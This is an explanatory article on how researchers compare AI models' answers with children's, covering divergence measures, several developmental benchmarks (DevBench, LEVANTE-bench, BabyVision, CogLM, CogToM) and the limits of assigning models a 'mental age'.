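To compare wrong answers, researchers need to know how often children and the model choose each option. They can then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of proportions is from another:

D = Σ c × ln(c / m)

For each option, c is the proportion of children who choose it and m is the proportion of runs in which the model does. We multiply c by the natural logarithm of c/m, and Σ means we add up the results for all the options. The total is zero if the proportions are identical and has no upper limit.

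Here is an invented question that children and two models all get right 60% of the time:

| Option | Children | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| First wrong answer | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Second wrong answer | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Third wrong answer | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Divergence from children | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

For Model A, the right answer adds nothing, because ln(0.60/0.60) is zero. The first wrong answer adds 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.122, and the other two each subtract 0.035, which leaves 0.05. For Model B, the first wrong answer adds 0.538, the second adds nothing and the third subtracts 0.090, which leaves 0.45. Model A's most common wrong answer is the same as the children's, while Model B's is one that children rarely choose. Comparing accuracy alone would not show this difference.

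### DevBench

This way of comparing models with children comes from DevBench, a set of seven language tasks that Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DEVBENCH*. In its vocabulary task, 1,780 people, from three-year-olds to adults, heard a word and chose one of four pictures. The researchers used each model to score how well each picture matched the word, then turned the scores into proportions. Before measuring the divergence, they adjusted each model's confidence to bring its answers as close as possible to people's.

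The less accurate models answered more like younger children, and the more accurate models answered more like older children and adults. One model, OpenCLIP, changed in the same way during training, with early versions most similar to younger children and later versions most similar to older participants.

None of the models came close to substituting for a person. When the researchers split the people into two random groups, the groups' vocabulary answers diverged by 0.09, while the closest model diverged from people by 0.18. On a grammar test, the two groups diverged by 0.03 and the closest model diverged from people by 0.58. Some of the largest differences were on ambiguous questions, such as one that asked for a lollipop and also offered a picture of candy.

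One of the models, CVCL, was trained on video from a camera worn on a child's head. Its vocabulary answers were no closer to people's than an untrained network's were. Another task tested whether models and infants treat the same pictures as similar. CVCL matched infants better than the other trained models did, and Tan and colleagues suggest that it represents pictures more as infants do. But the untrained network had a similarity score of 0.246, compared with 0.138 for CVCL and 0.251 between two groups of infants. The child's video therefore can't explain CVCL's lead over the other trained models, and the test may mostly reflect simple visual properties of the pictures.

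The models in DevBench are now several years old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

### LEVANTE-bench: 1,547 children and 22 models

*LEVANTE-bench*, from June 2026, makes all three comparisons across a wider range of abilities. It uses 309,108 answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. Of these children, 1,020 took the tests at school in Colombia, 339 at home in Germany and 188 in a laboratory in Canada. The project isn't designed to compare children between countries, because the samples and testing conditions differed.

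The researchers chose six tasks:

| Task | What the test-taker does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Picks the picture that matches a word | 4 |
| Sentence understanding | Picks the picture that matches a sentence | 4 |
| Mathematics | Identifies and compares numbers, and solves arithmetic and fraction problems | 4 |
| Theory of mind | Answers questions about what characters in a story believe and feel | 2 to 4 |
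| Matrix reasoning | Picks the picture that completes a three-by-three pattern | 4 |
| Mental rotation | Picks which of two shapes is a turned copy of another and which is its mirror image | 2 |

They tested GPT-5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and 19 open models with 256 million to 38 billion parameters. The open models came from the Gemma 4, InternVL 3.5, Qwen 3.5, SmolVLM 2 and TinyLLaVA families. Each model answered every question at least ten times in English, with the options in varying order.

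Larger models were generally more accurate. Models did fairly well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics, but even the three commercial models did poorly on matrix reasoning. Every model's accuracy on mental rotation was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers tried many prompts on several smaller models, but no prompt reliably got a model above chance on mental rotation. The three of these models that had extra training in spatial reasoning all scored 59%, a score that a model could also get by always choosing the same position. Other kinds of vision network can solve such problems, so not every system that processes images has this difficulty.

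The results don't show whether a model failed because it couldn't imagine the shape turning or because it couldn't tell a shape from its mirror image even without rotation. Showing the shapes unrotated would separate these explanations. The commercial models also had a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer and the open models had 1,024, which may have been too few for some models to finish reasoning about a difficult picture.

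Tasks that were hard for children tended to be hard for models too, and this pattern was stronger in larger and more accurate models. But the results of two random groups of children matched each other much more closely than any model's results matched the children's. The comparison uses only six tasks, so even a correlation of 0.8 could plausibly be due to chance.

Within each task, most correlations between how hard questions were for models and for children were positive but small, though they were slightly higher for larger models. In mathematics, children had the most trouble with multiplication and fractions, while models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture. Children did better on questions about what was really true in a story than on questions about false beliefs, but models did about equally well on both.

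A low correlation can also have other causes. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question in this analysis right, so there was no pattern of errors to compare with children's. The paper also reports that flat shapes were easier to rotate than solid ones for children but harder for models. The models scored close to chance on this task, so that difference may mean little.

The researchers grouped children by ability and measured how far each model's answers diverged from each group's. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, smaller models answered more like less able children, who were often younger, and larger models answered more like more able children. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the results depended more on the particular model. In mental rotation, the models hardly differed. Each question in that task has only one wrong answer, so the divergence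 can reflect only how often errors occurred.

### Do small models make childlike mistakes?

The divergence covers right answers as well as wrong ones, so two groups can look similar just because they are about equally accurate. The similarity between small models and young children is therefore not enough to show that they make the same mistakes.

If a model guesses evenly among four options, and children's errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones, the model's divergence is 0.05 from young children who are right 40% of the time and 0.95 from older children who are right 90% of the time. The model seems far more like the younger children, even though it is only guessing and shares no particular misunderstanding with them.

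The calculation also depends heavily on options that a model never chooses. The researchers added 10⁻¹² to every proportion to avoid dividing by zero. If 5% of children choose an option and the model never does in its ten runs, that option alone adds about 1.2 to the divergence, more than twice Model B's total in the invented example. Yet a model that chooses the option 5% of the time has a 60% chance of never choosing it in ten runs.

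This rule particularly affects consistent models. A model that is right in all ten runs will diverge greatly from any group of children who often make mistakes, and much less from children who rarely do. Larger models could therefore seem closer to more able children even if the models' few mistakes were nothing like the children's.

The simplest fix is to compare only the wrong answers. In the invented example, the first option made up 75% of the children's wrong answers, 50% of Model A's and 12.5% of Model B's. The divergence from the children becomes 0.13 for Model A and 1.12 for Model B. If small models were still closer to young children on this measure, that would be much better evidence that they make childlike mistakes. More runs per question would also help.

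### BabyVision: below the average three-year-old

BabyVision (Chen and colleagues, January 2026) reported that most leading models did worse than the average three-year-old at simple visual puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview consistently scored above that level, and it was about 20 percentage points below six-year-olds.

Children answered only 20 of the benchmark's 388 questions. The researchers tested 80 children from a single school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, and gave each group one 45-minute class period. The 16 adults, all of whom had at least a bachelor's degree, answered all 388.

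Twenty questions are too few to represent the benchmark's 22 types of puzzle well. Each question is worth five percentage points, so the gap between Gemini and the six-year-olds is about four questions. If a model can solve half of all such puzzles, its score on a random 20 will often be off by ten points. The children's averages have the same problem, because testing more children on the same 20 questions doesn't show how they would do on other questions.

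According to the paper's abstract, even three-year-olds can solve such tasks "effortlessly", but the paper's results contradict this. The six-year-olds can't have scored above 100%, so Gemini must have scored about 80% or less. The average three-year-old scored lower than Gemini, and must therefore have missed at least four of the 20 questions.

Scores on the full benchmark have since risen quickly. The Chinese company Alibaba's AI team, Qwen, published newer results in August 2026 with its model Qwen3.8-27B:

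| Test-taker | Results published | Score without code | Score with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | January 2026 | 94.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2026 | 49.7% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | January 2026 | 34.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 14.2% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | August 2026 | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | August 2026 | 28.9% | – |
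| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2026 | 12.6% | – |

Qwen3.8-27B scored more than twice as high as Qwen3.6-27B, although both have 27 billion parameters. The claim that most leading models are worse than three-year-olds may therefore be out of date. Checking it would require testing newer models on the 20 questions the children answered, rather than relying on scores for all 388 questions.

In the August results, running code raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 20 points. Code lets a model enlarge part of a picture, for example, or measure it. The children had no such tools, so a score with code is harder to compare with theirs.

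### A mental age of 20

A mental age is the age at which the average person gets the same score. In *CogLM*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a cognitive age of 20.0. Yet GPT-5.2, a much later model from the same company, did not consistently outscore three-year-olds on BabyVision. These results can both be right, because CogLM uses written questions and BabyVision uses pictures, but then neither result gives a model's mental age in general.

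CogLM has 1,220 multiple-choice questions about ten abilities, arranged by Piaget's four stages. One first-stage question is whether a ball is still on the table when a cloth covers it, and another is what colour snow is. Later-stage tasks include finding the formula for a number sequence and putting activities in an order that follows a set of rules.

To turn scores into ages, the researchers gave questionnaires to 207 people aged 6 to 20. They discarded those completed in under ten minutes, which left 141. They corrected each score for guessing, so that zero means chance level and one means perfect. They then used 80% of the questionnaires to find the combination of the four stage scores that best predicted age.

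The paper gives only the ratio of the four weights, but we can work out the rest from its published scores:

Age ≈ 3.7 + 2.6 × S1 + 6.7 × S2 + 3.6 × S3 + 6.4 × S4

S1 to S4 are the corrected scores for the four stages. The formula gives a cognitive age of 3.7 for a test-taker who guesses every answer, although nobody in the sample was younger than six. The maximum, for a test-taker who gets everything right, is about 23. The adults in the study had a cognitive age of 21.5, so a cognitive age of 20 is close to the maximum and can't distinguish a 20-year-old from a 50-year-old.

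The formula worked well for people, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between predicted and real ages on the remaining questionnaires. A weighted total is a reasonable summary of people's development because their abilities tend to improve together as they grow up and go to school, but a model's abilities need not improve together.

GPT-4 was almost perfect at deduction but scored 59.4% at planning, compared with 95.6% for adults. Because the formula adds all the scores together, this weakness in planning lowered its cognitive age by only about nine months. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a cognitive age of 16.1 but a planning score of 6.7%, barely better than guessing, which is an unlikely combination for a 16-year-old.

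### An average that describes no child

Tests designed for real children can produce equally odd profiles. In May 2026, Shen and colleagues tested AI agents on ten tasks modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, which the agents completed by clicking and typing in a browser. The researchers used tables of results by age to convert the agents' scores to a scale on which children of any age average 100 and about two-thirds score between 85 and 115.

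The table shows how four models compared with ten-year-olds when the prompt told them to act that age:

| Model | Overall | Verbal | Working memory | Visual and abstract reasoning | Processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 128 | 167 | 180 | 89 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 120 | 174 | 180 | 56 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 116 | 167 | 180 | 58 | 59 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 91 | 106 | 159 | 66 | 45 |

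GPT-5.4's overall score of 120 would be typical of a bright ten-year-old, but it is an average of extremely high and very low scores. Only about one child in 20 million would score 180, so researchers could not have tested enough children to establish what that score means. The low speed scores are also hard to interpret, because they partly measure how fast an agent can operate a browser.

Naming an age in the prompt didn't make the agents perform like children of that age. GPT-5.4 got 53% of the available points when the prompt gave its age as seven, 46% at 13 and 52% at 16. When the researchers also limited its vocabulary, memory and reasoning to suit each age, its scores rose steadily from 41% for the youngest age group to 50% for the oldest. But they had chosen and adjusted these limits to produce childlike results, so the rise shows that the limits worked, not that the model had a particular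 age of its own.

### Later abilities before earlier ones

Giving a model a mental age makes even less sense if it passes tasks for older children and fails tasks for younger ones. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 46 written tasks about other people's thoughts and feelings. They arranged six of the tasks in the order children usually master them, up to about age six.

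Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71% on these tasks, in order from the one children pass earliest to the one they pass latest. Much stronger models also had uneven scores. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a late task about hidden emotions but only 62% on an earlier one about whether seeing something leads to knowing it. This resembles CoreCognition's finding that models did best on the abilities it classed as late.

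Tong and colleagues suggest that models imitate social understanding by matching patterns in language, whereas children develop it through perception and experience. The results fit that explanation, but also others. Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5% on the earliest task, far below the 25% expected by chance, so something was leading it to a wrong answer. It may have confused its own preferences with another person's, or a detail in the wording may have misled it.

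The earliest task comes from an experiment in which toddlers give an adult the food that the adult seems to like, even if the toddlers prefer another. A toddler only has to see the adult's face and hand over some food, while a model has to read a story, interpret four written options and reply with a letter. No children took the written versions, so we don't know whether the tasks would have the same order of difficulty for them as the originals.

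GPT-5.1's high score should also be treated with some caution, because the model helped to write the benchmark. The researchers used it to generate most of the questions, and they revised or discarded questions when its answers differed from those of human annotators. This may have removed some questions that GPT-5.1 would have got wrong. The model's role also makes the 62% more surprising, since it still failed many questions it had helped to produce.

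### When an age equivalent is meaningful

A model's age equivalent is meaningful only if children of several ages took the same version of the test and their average scores rose clearly with age. The model's score must also fall within the range of those averages. If 12-year-olds and adults both average 95%, a model that scores 95% could be assigned either age.

The Rasch formula can also show whether a model's pattern of answers fits its overall score. A model whose score gives it an ability of 0 should get a question with a difficulty of −2 right 88% of the time and one with a difficulty of 2 right 12% of the time. Leaving guessing aside, it should miss the easy question and solve the hard one in only about 1.4% of such pairs. If a model does this often, its ability score and any age based on it are poor summaries of what it can do.

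When a model's score is matched to a child's age, a small change to the prompt shouldn't change that age much. In the prompt study for *LEVANTE-bench*, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters scored between 48% and 84% on vocabulary, depending on the instructions, so it could seem much older or younger.

A model can meet these conditions on one test without having an overall mental age. It would be reasonable to say that a model, with a particular prompt, matches as many words to pictures as the average six-year-old. That could help someone choose a model for a vocabulary game, but they still wouldn't know whether the model can count the objects in the pictures.
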